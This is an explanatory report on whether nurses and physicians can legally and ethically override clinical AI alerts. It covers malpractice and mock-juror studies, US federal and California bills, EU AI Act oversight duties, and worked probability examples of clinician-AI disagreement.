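A malpractice claim normally requires an injury. Melissa Beebe's patient apparently suffered no harm beyond a blood draw, so he would have had little to sue over even if following the alert was a mistake. For the same reason, an override that protects a patient from the AI's error will rarely lead to a lawsuit. Clinicians are therefore likely to hear more about overrides that ended in lawsuits than about those that prevented harm.

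The standard of care can also change as hospitals adopt new tools. Once most hospitals use a particular AI, an expert may testify that a competent clinician would have consulted it. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) expect that when a psychiatrist departs from an algorithm's recommendation and harm follows, courts will have to decide whether the psychiatrist used prudent judgement or negligently disregarded an available tool.

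### What mock jurors decided

Few courts have ruled on such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each member of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. An AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then assessed whether the physician had acted reasonably.

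When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not give physicians similar protection. Physicians who provide standard care against an AI's advice may therefore have less legal protection than the traditional standard suggests.

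The first result matters most for sepsis alerts, because the protocol attached to an alert is usually standard care. A nurse or doctor who departs from it for an unusual patient rejects both the AI's advice and standard care, the combination in which the AI's advice most clearly added to the legal risk. However, the scenarios varied whether the recommended care was standard, and standard care can be wrong for a particular patient, as Adam Hart thought the fluids were for his patient.

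In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had about 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version of a case, but the AI's role varied. The table gives the approximate share of participants who sided with the patient.

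| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share siding against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was not statistically significantly lower than when there was no AI.

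This may be fair, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has more information than one who receives no warning. But the dismissal is less careless if the warnings are often false. Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants the AI's error rates, which made them more lenient towards the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case. Accurate records of false alarms may therefore help a hospital's clinicians defend a reasonable override.

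Overriding an AI warning carries more legal risk than following it, even when most warnings are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding and only ten patients have a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses every flag is right 90 times, but the ten patients whose bleeds she misses have grounds to sue. If she orders another test for every patient, 90 of them are tested unnecessarily, which seldom causes enough harm for a lawsuit. Ordering the test may also be the right decision, since a missed bleed can be fatal. The incentive to follow the AI is more dangerous when the recommended step can itself cause serious harm, such as giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with kidney failure.

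Neither experiment reproduces a trial. Participants read short summaries and did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. Many claims also never reach a jury. The studies measured the public's judgements of clinicians, so they cannot show whether clinicians anticipate those judgements or change their decisions because of them.

### How clinicians keep the liability while the AI gains authority

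Madeira and colleagues describe a situation in which "liability remains human while practical epistemic authority shifts toward the system". The clinician still signs the order and is responsible for it, but the software increasingly determines what it contains. This begins when an institution presents an AI as validated. Clinicians may then feel exposed if they depart from its output without documenting why, but equally exposed if they follow it and the patient is harmed. If the output is hard to question and time is short, deferring may seem easier to defend. A protocol that gives an alert real authority can cause the same shift.

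A policy that leaves the final decision to the clinician gives her grounds to override the AI before treatment, but after an injury the developer and the hospital can cite it as evidence that the decision was hers. That argument is fair if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently, but much weaker if she needed a physician's permission and could not reach one.

Madeira and colleagues propose dividing accountability according to who controlled a risk and could have prevented it. Developers would answer for design and validation, hospitals for training, local testing and workflow, and clinicians for judgement about the patient. They also want clinicians to record their reasons in high-stakes cases whether they follow the AI or override it. Overriding would then no longer be the only choice that needs an explanation, but clinicians would have more documentation to complete.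 They present these ideas as proposals, not settled European law.

A national survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively, has been cited as evidence that liability affects care before anyone sues. Defensive practice was more common among women and among younger and less experienced psychiatrists, while having faced a complaint was not the main difference between those who practised defensively and those who did not. The survey did not concern AI, and Italian psychiatrists can be held responsible for some of what their patients do. Still, it suggests that changing the law may have little effect if clinicians' fears do not depend closely on their experience of complaints.

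### The federal Right to Override Act

Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It has not become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* defines an override as a decision contrary to an AI system's output. It covers licensed, registered and certified health professionals, including nurses, home health aides and people who decide whether an insurer will pay for treatment. It would also protect physicians with the right to admit patients to a hospital, even if the hospital did not employ them. Covered employers range from hospitals and health insurers to a school with a nurse's office.

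An employer that uses clinical AI would have to adopt a policy allowing professionals to override it in time to affect care. Professionals could do so when acting within their scope of practice (the tasks their licence permits) if they judged the override appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The employer would also have to tell staff about this right and train them in when and how to use it. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would review the policy every quarter.

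The bill would also bar employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional overrides the AI, except when informing the patient about a decision or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or another violation of law. Employers could still review how well the AI performs. The restriction would ease the worry that managers will use override rates against staff, but it might make it harder to help clinicians who repeatedly reject good advice.

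Two federal departments would enforce the bill. The health department's Office for Civil Rights would handle complaints about employers' policies and could impose fines. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, which includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. Its fines could reach $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations.

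Workers could also sue. A court could order an employer to reinstate a worker while the case was pending and to pay up to three times the worker's losses. Separate damages would range from $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation over an override, and from $10,000 to $100,000 for each violation of the whistleblower provisions.

For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The worker only has to show that the override contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the override. This would help a nurse whose manager gave several reasons for disciplining her.

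The bill's protection depends largely on whether the professional judged the override appropriate, and the bill does not explicitly require that judgement to be reasonable. Its section on retaliation covers only overrides, so it would not protect a nurse whose employer blamed her for following a wrong recommendation. Even if the bill protected a nurse from her employer, a patient could still sue her for malpractice.

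### California's AB 2575

California's legislature went further with AB 2575, which covered both retaliation and liability. Both houses passed the bill on 31 August 2026, with a final vote of 51 to 16 in the Assembly, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), which reproduces the final text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

The employment section barred employers from retaliating against workers providing direct patient care "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, a CDSS. Workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies. But these duties did not include following a policy that required them to accept the AI's output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it.

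That exception might have helped Beebe, but a hospital could have argued that its sepsis protocol was a treatment policy that happened to begin with an alert, not a rule about deferring to AI. It could also have argued that it disciplined her for delaying care, so the override was not the sole reason. The federal bill's "contributing" test would be much easier for a worker to meet.

The liability section of AB 2575 would have barred developers and hospitals from using superseding cause as a defence. A superseding cause is an event so independent of an earlier mistake that it breaks the legal link between that mistake and the injury. Suppose a faulty tool assigns a low risk to a patient with sepsis, a nurse does not override the score, and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, so the developer owes nothing.

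Under the section, a developer could still have presented evidence that the nurse was partly at fault, and a jury could have assigned her, for example, 30 percent of the responsibility. The developer could also have offered evidence of its own precautions, including clear warnings about the tool's limits. The section did not apply to malpractice claims against licensed clinicians who provide direct care, so patients could have sued them as before.

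The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) describes an existing California law that prevents developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, they can still try to blame the clinician who failed to stop it. They may not often succeed, because courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and decades of research on automation bias make it hard to call a missed AI error unforeseeable.

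#### The sponsors' case and the opponents' objections

Assembly Member Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told the committee that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers risk blame when they follow a recommendation that fails. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill. National Nurses United argued in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that it would stop developers and employers from making a health worker the scapegoat for harm caused by their systems.

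The opposing coalition included hospitals, insurers, life-science companies and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), sent to senators on 18 August, the coalition objected that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override a CDSS without review or supervision. It also argued that a hospital could be liable for using peer review or discipline to correct a clinician who had harmed a patient by ignoring the AI.

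The danger behind the objection is real, since good alerts prevent harm and clinicians sometimes reject them without justification. But the final text limited clinicians' authority by keeping the standard of care and allowing an employer to show that it had acted because a worker failed to meet it. In cases with mixed motives, a hospital still could not be sure in advance that an investigator would accept its explanation.

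The coalition also complained about the cost of disclosing how each tool worked, especially for older software and for hospitals with little money. LegiScan's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces a June version that would have required hospitals to give staff, on request, an inventory of their systems with information about training data and validation. The legislature removed these requirements before the final vote, so that objection does not apply to the bill Newsom received. However, the disclosures could have helped clinicians decide when to override.

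An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited employers from using technology to replace or limit professional judgement. Technology groups replied that image-reading software in radiology already replaces part of that judgement, to patients' benefit. The committee's amendments removed the prohibition and narrowed the ban on retaliation to decisions based "solely" on an override or on reliance. The compromise made the bill easier for employers to accept but gave Newsom one of his reasons for rejecting it.

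#### The veto

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed the bill for two reasons. He considered the "solely based on" standard impractical, and he said the Labor Commissioner, the state official who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He still praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

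The legislature had tried to avoid the second problem. The final text required the commissioner to decide whether retaliation had occurred, but not to make a final determination of whether the worker had met the standard of care. In many disputes, however, the two questions would have been hard to separate. If a hospital said it had disciplined a nurse because her override endangered a patient, the commissioner would have needed some view of whether that reason was credible.

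Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the veto message does not discuss the liability section. Newsom's opinion of that section is therefore unknown. A future bill could separate it from the ban on retaliation, because neither of his stated objections applies to it.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that, despite the veto, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labour leaders had pressed for. The California Nurses Association's president called it a historic day, while the head of the state labour federation said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare.

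### What AB 1979 protects

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day. From 1 January 2027, it will require hospitals, clinics and medical offices to take reasonable steps to protect independent professional judgement when a CDSS informs a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI perform clinical tasks that require a licence independently, or direct unlicensed staff in those tasks.

Lawyers describe the main duty in slightly different ways. Holland & Knight says employers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement. In *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), Sheppard says they must preserve the provider's ability to exercise it. Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, also spoke of professionals keeping "the ability to exercise professional judgment". On Sheppard's reading, a hospital would have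 to give a nurse a realistic opportunity to think independently about every alert, but would not have to prove that she did.

A rule like the one Beebe described would be harder to defend under AB 1979, especially if no physician was available to approve an override. But "reasonable steps" could mean a written policy and a training session in one hospital and a doctor on call in another. The duty also applies only within a provider's scope of practice, so it would not let a nurse order a treatment that only a physician may prescribe.

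AB 1979 lacks the main protections in AB 2575. It does not specifically ban retaliation for an override, give workers a new way to complain to the Labor Commissioner, or remove the superseding-cause defence. Professional boards are largely responsible for enforcing it. The Medical Board of California, for example, could act against a physician who violated the law, and licensing boards can seek court orders against AI use that amounts to practising without a licence. These powers are better suited to stopping an unlawful arrangement than to reinstating a nurse who was fired for an override.

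Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies have criticized the law from the other side. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* reported that they considered its definition of AI too broad because it could include widely used tools that other rules already cover.

Another bill that Newsom signed, SB 947, may fill part of the gap. Holland & Knight explains that from July 2027, California employers may not discipline or dismiss someone on the basis of software output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. A hospital could not discipline a nurse solely because an automated score penalised frequent overrides, but a manager who disapproved of those overrides might be able to supply the other evidence.

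### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

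Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dismiss button is therefore not enough if the person using it has no authority to depart from the protocol behind the recommendation.

The Act does not require the overseer to be the nurse who receives an alert. A hospital might give the role to a senior physician, who could be difficult to reach at night. The duties fall on companies and hospitals, and Article 14 does not itself protect an employee from discipline after an override. Reversing an output does not undo treatment the patient has already received, so the right to stop a step has to be available before someone carries it out.

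Madeira and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date for the main high-risk duties, but the EU has since postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set two later dates. For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Many diagnostic tools and risk alerts are likely to fall into the second group.

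Complying with the Act does not determine who pays for an injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence, and in some circumstances it lets courts presume a defect or causal link that a patient cannot easily prove. But a patient's claim may instead be that a hospital introduced a sound tool without training staff or giving them a way to escalate disagreements. Madeira and colleagues explain that national negligence law still governs such claims, because the European Commission listed a proposed directive on fault-based AI liability for withdrawal in 2025.

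### Would a legal right to override change what happens at the bedside?

There is no direct evidence yet of how the American bills would affect clinicians' decisions to override AI, because S. 2997 and AB 2575 did not become law and AB 1979 has not taken effect. Earlier studies and cases suggest that a law's effect depends on what is stopping the clinician from overriding.

A legal right to override would help most where an employer forbids overrides or requires permission for them. Some nurses in the National Nurses United survey reported each of these restrictions. A law that invalidated such rules would let those nurses override on their own authority, provided their employers revised the protocols and told the nurses.

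It would help less for someone who misunderstands the rules, as Beebe may have done, or who cannot act on them. Hospital guidelines supported refusing the order in Hofling's experiment, but nearly all the nurses were still ready to obey the supposed doctor. The training and notices in S. 2997 would inform clinicians of the right, but they may not be enough when a supervisor gives the order.

Legal protection is also limited by time, because a retaliation complaint can take months and a nurse with a deteriorating patient has minutes to decide. The prospect of compensation may reassure her, but she still needs someone to approve another treatment. Hart, for example, could refuse to give the fluids, but a physician had to order the dopamine.

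A ban on retaliation would protect physicians' jobs but leave the malpractice incentives in place. The radiologist in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment had a free choice, yet participants judged the same mistake more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. Ryan and colleagues suggested that physicians may see more legal risk in declining a recommended treatment than in adding one. Changing the superseding-cause rule might make hospitals and developers more careful, but physicians could still be sued.

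A right to override would not help clinicians who miss the AI's error or are persuaded by its recommendation. It could do harm where clinicians already override too readily, as prescribers did with high-priority drug interaction alerts. If the law protects every sincere override, hospitals will find it harder to correct that habit. If it protects only reasonable overrides, hospitals could still correct the habit, but a nurse would have to predict at the bedside whether someone else would later consider her judgement reasonable.

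## When a clinician and an AI disagree, whose judgement should prevail?

A clinician who has a legal right to override an AI must still decide when to use it. That depends on which of them is more likely to be right about the patient and on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Ethicists also disagree about whether being right more often is enough to justify having the final say.

### The odds in a disagreement

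In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a clinician was right in 80 percent before seeing any advice, and the AI was right in 90 percent. They disagreed in 260 cases. The AI was right in 180 of those and the clinician in 80, or 31 percent. The clinician's share is low because the AI agreed with most of the clinician's correct answers. A clinician who overrode the AI in every disagreement would make 100 more mistakes than one who always followed it.

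Now suppose the clinician sometimes has evidence that the AI never received, as Adam Hart may have had when he found the dialysis catheter. If the clinician has such evidence in half of the disagreements in which the clinician is right, but in only 5 percent of those in which the AI is right, then having it multiplies the odds that the clinician is right by ten.

| | Clinician right | AI right | Clinician's chance of being right |
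|---|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Extra evidence present | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| Extra evidence absent | 40 | 171 | 19% |

The same result follows from the odds. Without the evidence, the odds that the clinician is right are 80 to 180, or 0.44. Multiplying by ten gives 4.4, which is a probability of about 82 percent. A clinician who overrode the AI only when this evidence was present would be right in 931 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 900 for one who always followed the AI. Weaker evidence could also justify an override if it favoured the clinician's answer by more than 2.25 to 1 (180 divided by 80).

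The calculation assumes that each case has only two possible answers. With more, the clinician and the AI could both be wrong when they disagree. It also assumes that they err independently, which is how accuracies of 80 and 90 percent produce exactly 260 disagreements. A hospital that has counted its own disagreements can use those figures instead.

The evidence must also be new. If the catheter influenced the clinician's first answer, the 80 percent accuracy already reflects some of its value, and counting it again in full would exaggerate the case for an override. Clinicians may also overestimate how strongly their observations support their judgement.

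### Adding the cost of each mistake

Being more likely to be right does not always justify an override. If *p* is the probability that the clinician is right, the clinician should override when

*p* × harm of wrongly following > (1 − *p*) × harm of wrongly overriding.

Suppose a sepsis alert recommends a blood test and a large volume of fluid, and a clinician is deciding whether to decline each one. The harm scores below are invented, on a scale where 100 is a life-threatening injury. Wrongly withholding fluids scores only 20 because the clinician can treat the patient's blood pressure another way.

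| Step | Chance that the clinician is right to decline | Expected harm of following | Expected harm of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 82% | 0.82 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.18 × 100 = 18 |
| Fluids | 31% | 0.31 × 100 = 31 | 0.69 × 20 = 14 |

The clinician should draw blood for the test even though it is probably unnecessary, but withhold the fluids even though the alert is probably right to recommend them. The comparison behind these choices covers only harm to the patient, not the clinician's own risk of a lawsuit or reprimand.

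### Relative accuracy and shared errors

The 31 percent figure applies to one combination of accuracies. Hospitals can sort tasks into zones by how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician and how often one is right when the other is wrong. Each row of this table describes 1,000 invented yes-or-no cases.

| Accuracy (clinician / AI) | Errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Clinician right in a disagreement | Accuracy if every disagreement ended correctly |
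|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 90% | Mostly separate | 20 | 260 | 31% | 98% |
| 80% / 90% | Mostly shared | 90 | 120 | 8% | 91% |
| 90% / 90% | Mostly separate | 10 | 180 | 50% | 99% |
| 90% / 90% | Mostly shared | 90 | 20 | 50% | 91% |
| 90% / 80% | Mostly separate | 20 | 260 | 69% | 98% |
| 90% / 80% | Mostly shared | 90 | 120 | 92% | 91% |

When the AI is more accurate and it and the clinician make mostly the same errors, following the AI by default does little harm, because the clinician is right in only ten of the 120 disagreements. An override would need evidence that favours the clinician by more than 11 to 1. When the clinician is more accurate and they make mostly the same errors, the AI can correct few of the clinician's errors.

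Disagreements are most informative when the clinician and the AI are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Neither is then more likely to be right, and re-examining the cases where they disagree could raise accuracy from 90 to as much as 99 percent. Even a less accurate AI can be useful if its errors are independent of the clinician's. In the fifth row, the clinician should usually prevail, but the AI is right in 80 of the 260 disagreements, so dismissing it without re-examining the case would leave those 80 errors uncorrected.

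Agreement between the clinician and the AI is also less reassuring when they tend to make the same errors. If each is 90 percent accurate, about 1 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong when their errors are mostly separate, and about 9 percent when their errors mostly overlap.

A hospital can place a task in one of these zones only if it knows what clinicians thought before they saw the AI's output. The same tool may also belong in different zones for a specialist and a trainee, so one rule for all staff may give some too little authority and others too much.

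### Deferring to the more reliable party

If the AI is more accurate and the clinician has no extra evidence, following the AI makes a correct decision more likely. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Bjerring and Busch (2021), who argue that a practitioner with an epistemically superior AI ought to align her verdict with it. Bjerring and Busch have reservations about this conclusion because they think it violates central principles of patient-centred medicine.

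In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. As *The Deception of Certainty* explains, they discuss such conflicts as "peer disagreement", a dispute between two equally competent parties, and ask how much weight the clinician should give the algorithm. In a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, Grote and Berens suggest that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from several experts.

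They do not advocate deference without reservation. They worry, as Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) report in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, that doctors may become reluctant to make independent diagnoses if an AI can challenge them. Doctors might avoid suggesting rare diseases in particular, which could make diagnosis less accurate overall. An algorithm trained on experts' opinions may also repeat the mistakes that experts share.

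The main problem with deferring to an AI is that its average accuracy does not show whether it has the facts that matter for a particular patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that published claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy is a poor measure of treatment advice, which may have no single correct answer. A doctor who defers may also be unable to explain the decision to the patient.

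Those who favour deferring to the AI can reply that deference is only a default. Bjerring and Busch accept that a clinician's know-how may sometimes excuse departing from the AI's advice, but the clinician has to justify doing so. Pozzi and colleagues object that this still treats clinical experience as inferior evidence. But if local records show whether the clinician or the AI is less accurate, it is reasonable to ask the less accurate one for a justification. A hospital that has never compared the AI with its own clinicians on its own patients has little basis for demanding deference.

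A clinician can also take the AI's estimate into account without adopting its answer. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds the clinician's and the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the totals. If the clinician thinks heart failure is 70 percent likely and pneumonia 30 percent, while the AI gives 20 and 80 percent, the combined figures are 45 and 55 percent. The clinician would then have reason to investigate both.

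General practitioners seem to do something similar without being told to. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave them hypothetical cancer patients and advice from a validated risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave equal weight to their own judgement and the algorithm's. But equal weights are right only if the two are about equally reliable, and the doctor still has to decide whether the combined probability is high enough to act on.

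### Leaving the final word with the accountable clinician

Official guidance mostly favours the clinician. According to Pozzi and colleagues, the American Medical Association wants a person to be able to override an AI's output in nearly all medical decisions, and the World Health Organization also wants clinicians to have that power. Under the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, a human should make the final decision when it affects a person's life or quality of life, where time and circumstances permit.

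Kempt and colleagues defend this position by distinguishing three kinds of conflict, which they illustrate with breast cancer patients. In the first, the physician causes the conflict by recording the patient's previous treatment incorrectly. In the second, the system malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, which they call a meaningful disagreement, the physician finds no cancer but the system detects an early stage. Neither has made an obvious error, and the physician can see how the system might have reached its result.

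They argue that the physician should decide such cases because only a person can take responsibility for the outcome. This gives the physician a "prerogative to be wrong", but not a right to ignore the AI. They consider rejecting a reasonable AI diagnosis without adequate reasons as bad as dismissing a colleague's second opinion in the same way. They also argue that if two physicians make the same wrong diagnosis, the one who consulted an AI may deserve less blame, though both remain responsible.

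Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion by reasoning from the purpose of medicine. Following the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, they divide clinical judgement into three questions: what may be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. An AI can help with the first two, but they reserve the third for a clinician, who can weigh the medical facts against the patient's values and circumstances.

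But being accountable does not make someone more likely to be right, and accountability does little for a patient harmed by an avoidable mistake. Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England, in which people overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five passengers were seriously injured. They found little research on comparable harm from rejecting correct medical AI, although prescribers' unjustified overrides of drug interaction alerts show that the danger exists in medicine too. They also complain that clinicians have guidance to overrule an AI "when necessary" but no explanation of when that is.

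Supporters of giving clinicians the final word can answer that this authority does not excuse them from using good evidence. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that refusing without justification to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors would be a professional failure. Defenders of deference also expect clinicians to have reasons for rejecting reliable advice, but the two sides still differ over close cases. Kempt and colleagues let the physician break the tie, while a strict rule of deference would favour the more accurate party.

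On either view, a clinician at the bedside often cannot tell whether a disagreement is reasonable or caused by a malfunction, because finding out may require an investigation or knowing the patient's eventual outcome. A duty to give reasons should allow for bedside impressions that a clinician cannot express as a probability.

Kempt and colleagues write about physicians, so their argument does not directly support giving a nurse the final say. But its principle can partly extend to her. If she must answer for giving fluids, she should be able to decline to give them until someone with authority has considered her objection.

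### Asking another doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, the physician must obtain a second opinion from another physician. If the AI and the physician agree, no second opinion is needed.

The rule rests on a difference between consulting a colleague and consulting software. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and either may change their mind, but an AI does not respond to a doctor's reasons. Methods that highlight the features behind an AI's output leave the doctor to interpret them, so she may read her own assumptions into the result.

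Kempt and Nagel compare a clinician's disagreement with an AI to consulting a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. They argue that the first doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer explain it or take responsibility for it. The analogy works better for responsibility than for accuracy, because a diagnosis from a colleague with an excellent record would still be evidence, and ignoring it could harm the patient.

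In the 1,000 invented cases, the rule would send 260 to a second doctor. If that doctor settled 80 percent of them correctly, overall accuracy would be 92.8 percent, higher than the AI's 90 percent. The rule beats the AI only if the second doctor settles more than 69 percent correctly. That may be difficult if both doctors trained in the same way and tend to make the same mistakes. If the second doctor always repeated the first doctor's opinion, overall accuracy would fall to 80 percent.

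The rule also doesn't address the 20 cases in which the clinician and the AI agree on the wrong answer. In *Agree to disagree*, a response to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue for a symmetrical burden of proof, under which agreement would need justification too. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that such "false confirmation" affects 5 to 30 percent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. The rate is only 2 percent in the invented cases because both parties are fairly accurate and their errors are independent.

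Kempt and Nagel could reply that no practical rule will catch every error. Having a second doctor review all 1,000 cases would take almost four times as many reviews as checking only the disagreements, though Germany's breast cancer screening programme already requires a second expert reading. Hospitals could also check a random sample of agreements to estimate how often the clinician and the AI are both wrong, without reviewing every case twice.

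Clinicians could avoid the rule by reading the AI's answer first and fitting their own diagnosis to it. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge this in a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). They suggest either designing the software to respond only after the physician has made a diagnosis or appealing to physicians' ethics. The software is more dependable, because a busy doctor may not notice that the AI's answer has influenced her own.

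Delay is a more serious objection in an emergency. A second doctor may be unavailable, or may recommend a third treatment. The rule therefore works better for a scan that can wait until the afternoon than for a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

### Using the disagreement instead of choosing a winner

Pozzi and colleagues think all three approaches start from the wrong question. Their example is a 75-year-old who arrives in the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring without drugs. Research on such clots is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

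Dr. Parker and the AI may disagree for several reasons:

- **Evidence.** The AI may have relied mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker has examined the patient and heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners.
- **Weight.** Both may have the patient's bleeding history but differ on how much it should count against treatment.
- **Values.** Both recommendations could be cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. Which danger matters more depends partly on the patient.

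Each source of disagreement calls for a different response. Dr. Parker could look for missing evidence, repeat a test, consult a specialist or ask what the patient fears most. She could also compromise on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had proposed. Pozzi and colleagues would not count this as overruling the AI, because its output helped change her plan.

They also question whether either party should have epistemic authority at all. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's strict definition, under which an authority's statement gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Clinicians should rarely treat an AI's output this way, because they usually need to combine it with other information. The objection is weaker if epistemic authority is a matter of degree, because a clinician can then give a reliable AI considerable weight while still considering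 all the other evidence.

The proposal suits complex treatment decisions but is of limited help to someone who has to act within minutes. Pozzi and colleagues reject a standard protocol for every disagreement, but *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* calls for a structured procedure that protects the standards of clinical care. Without such a procedure, the most senior person may decide the outcome by rank.

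Pozzi and colleagues criticise second opinions partly because a pulmonary embolism needs prompt treatment, but gathering more evidence or repeating a test can also delay treatment. A compromise between two plans may combine their advantages, but it may also expose the patient to a drug's side effects without enough of its benefit. Compromise is not possible for some steps, such as drawing blood.

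Their best answer is that they accept that the simpler approaches of deferring, overriding or asking a colleague can each be appropriate, depending on why the clinician and the AI disagree. A hospital could therefore have a fixed procedure for urgent steps and leave more room for discussion when the patient is stable.

### What clinicians and patients say should happen

In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment, and 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should. In answer to a separate question, 30.5 percent agreed that the patient should choose.

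These students may have underestimated how often an accurate algorithm would be right. But the question was about treatment, and an algorithm's accuracy cannot determine what a patient values. Letting the patient choose is also difficult, because patients may be unable to judge either the clinical evidence or the AI, as *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* points out. Still, patients who cannot tell which reading of a scan is correct can decide how much risk of bleeding they would accept to prevent a clot.

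Practising clinicians also want the last word. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in England about patients with several long-term conditions. The participants wanted an experienced human clinician to make the final decision and to see the reasons for the AI's recommendation. Part of the explanation is that guidelines usually cover one disease at a time, so treating a patient with both depression and kidney failure may mean departing from at least one of them.

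Some of those who would have to call a second doctor find the idea less appealing. A medical student in *Novel Blended Learning on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Students* said that an unexpected AI result would make them insecure and that they would then ask a senior physician, which would put them back where they had been without the AI.

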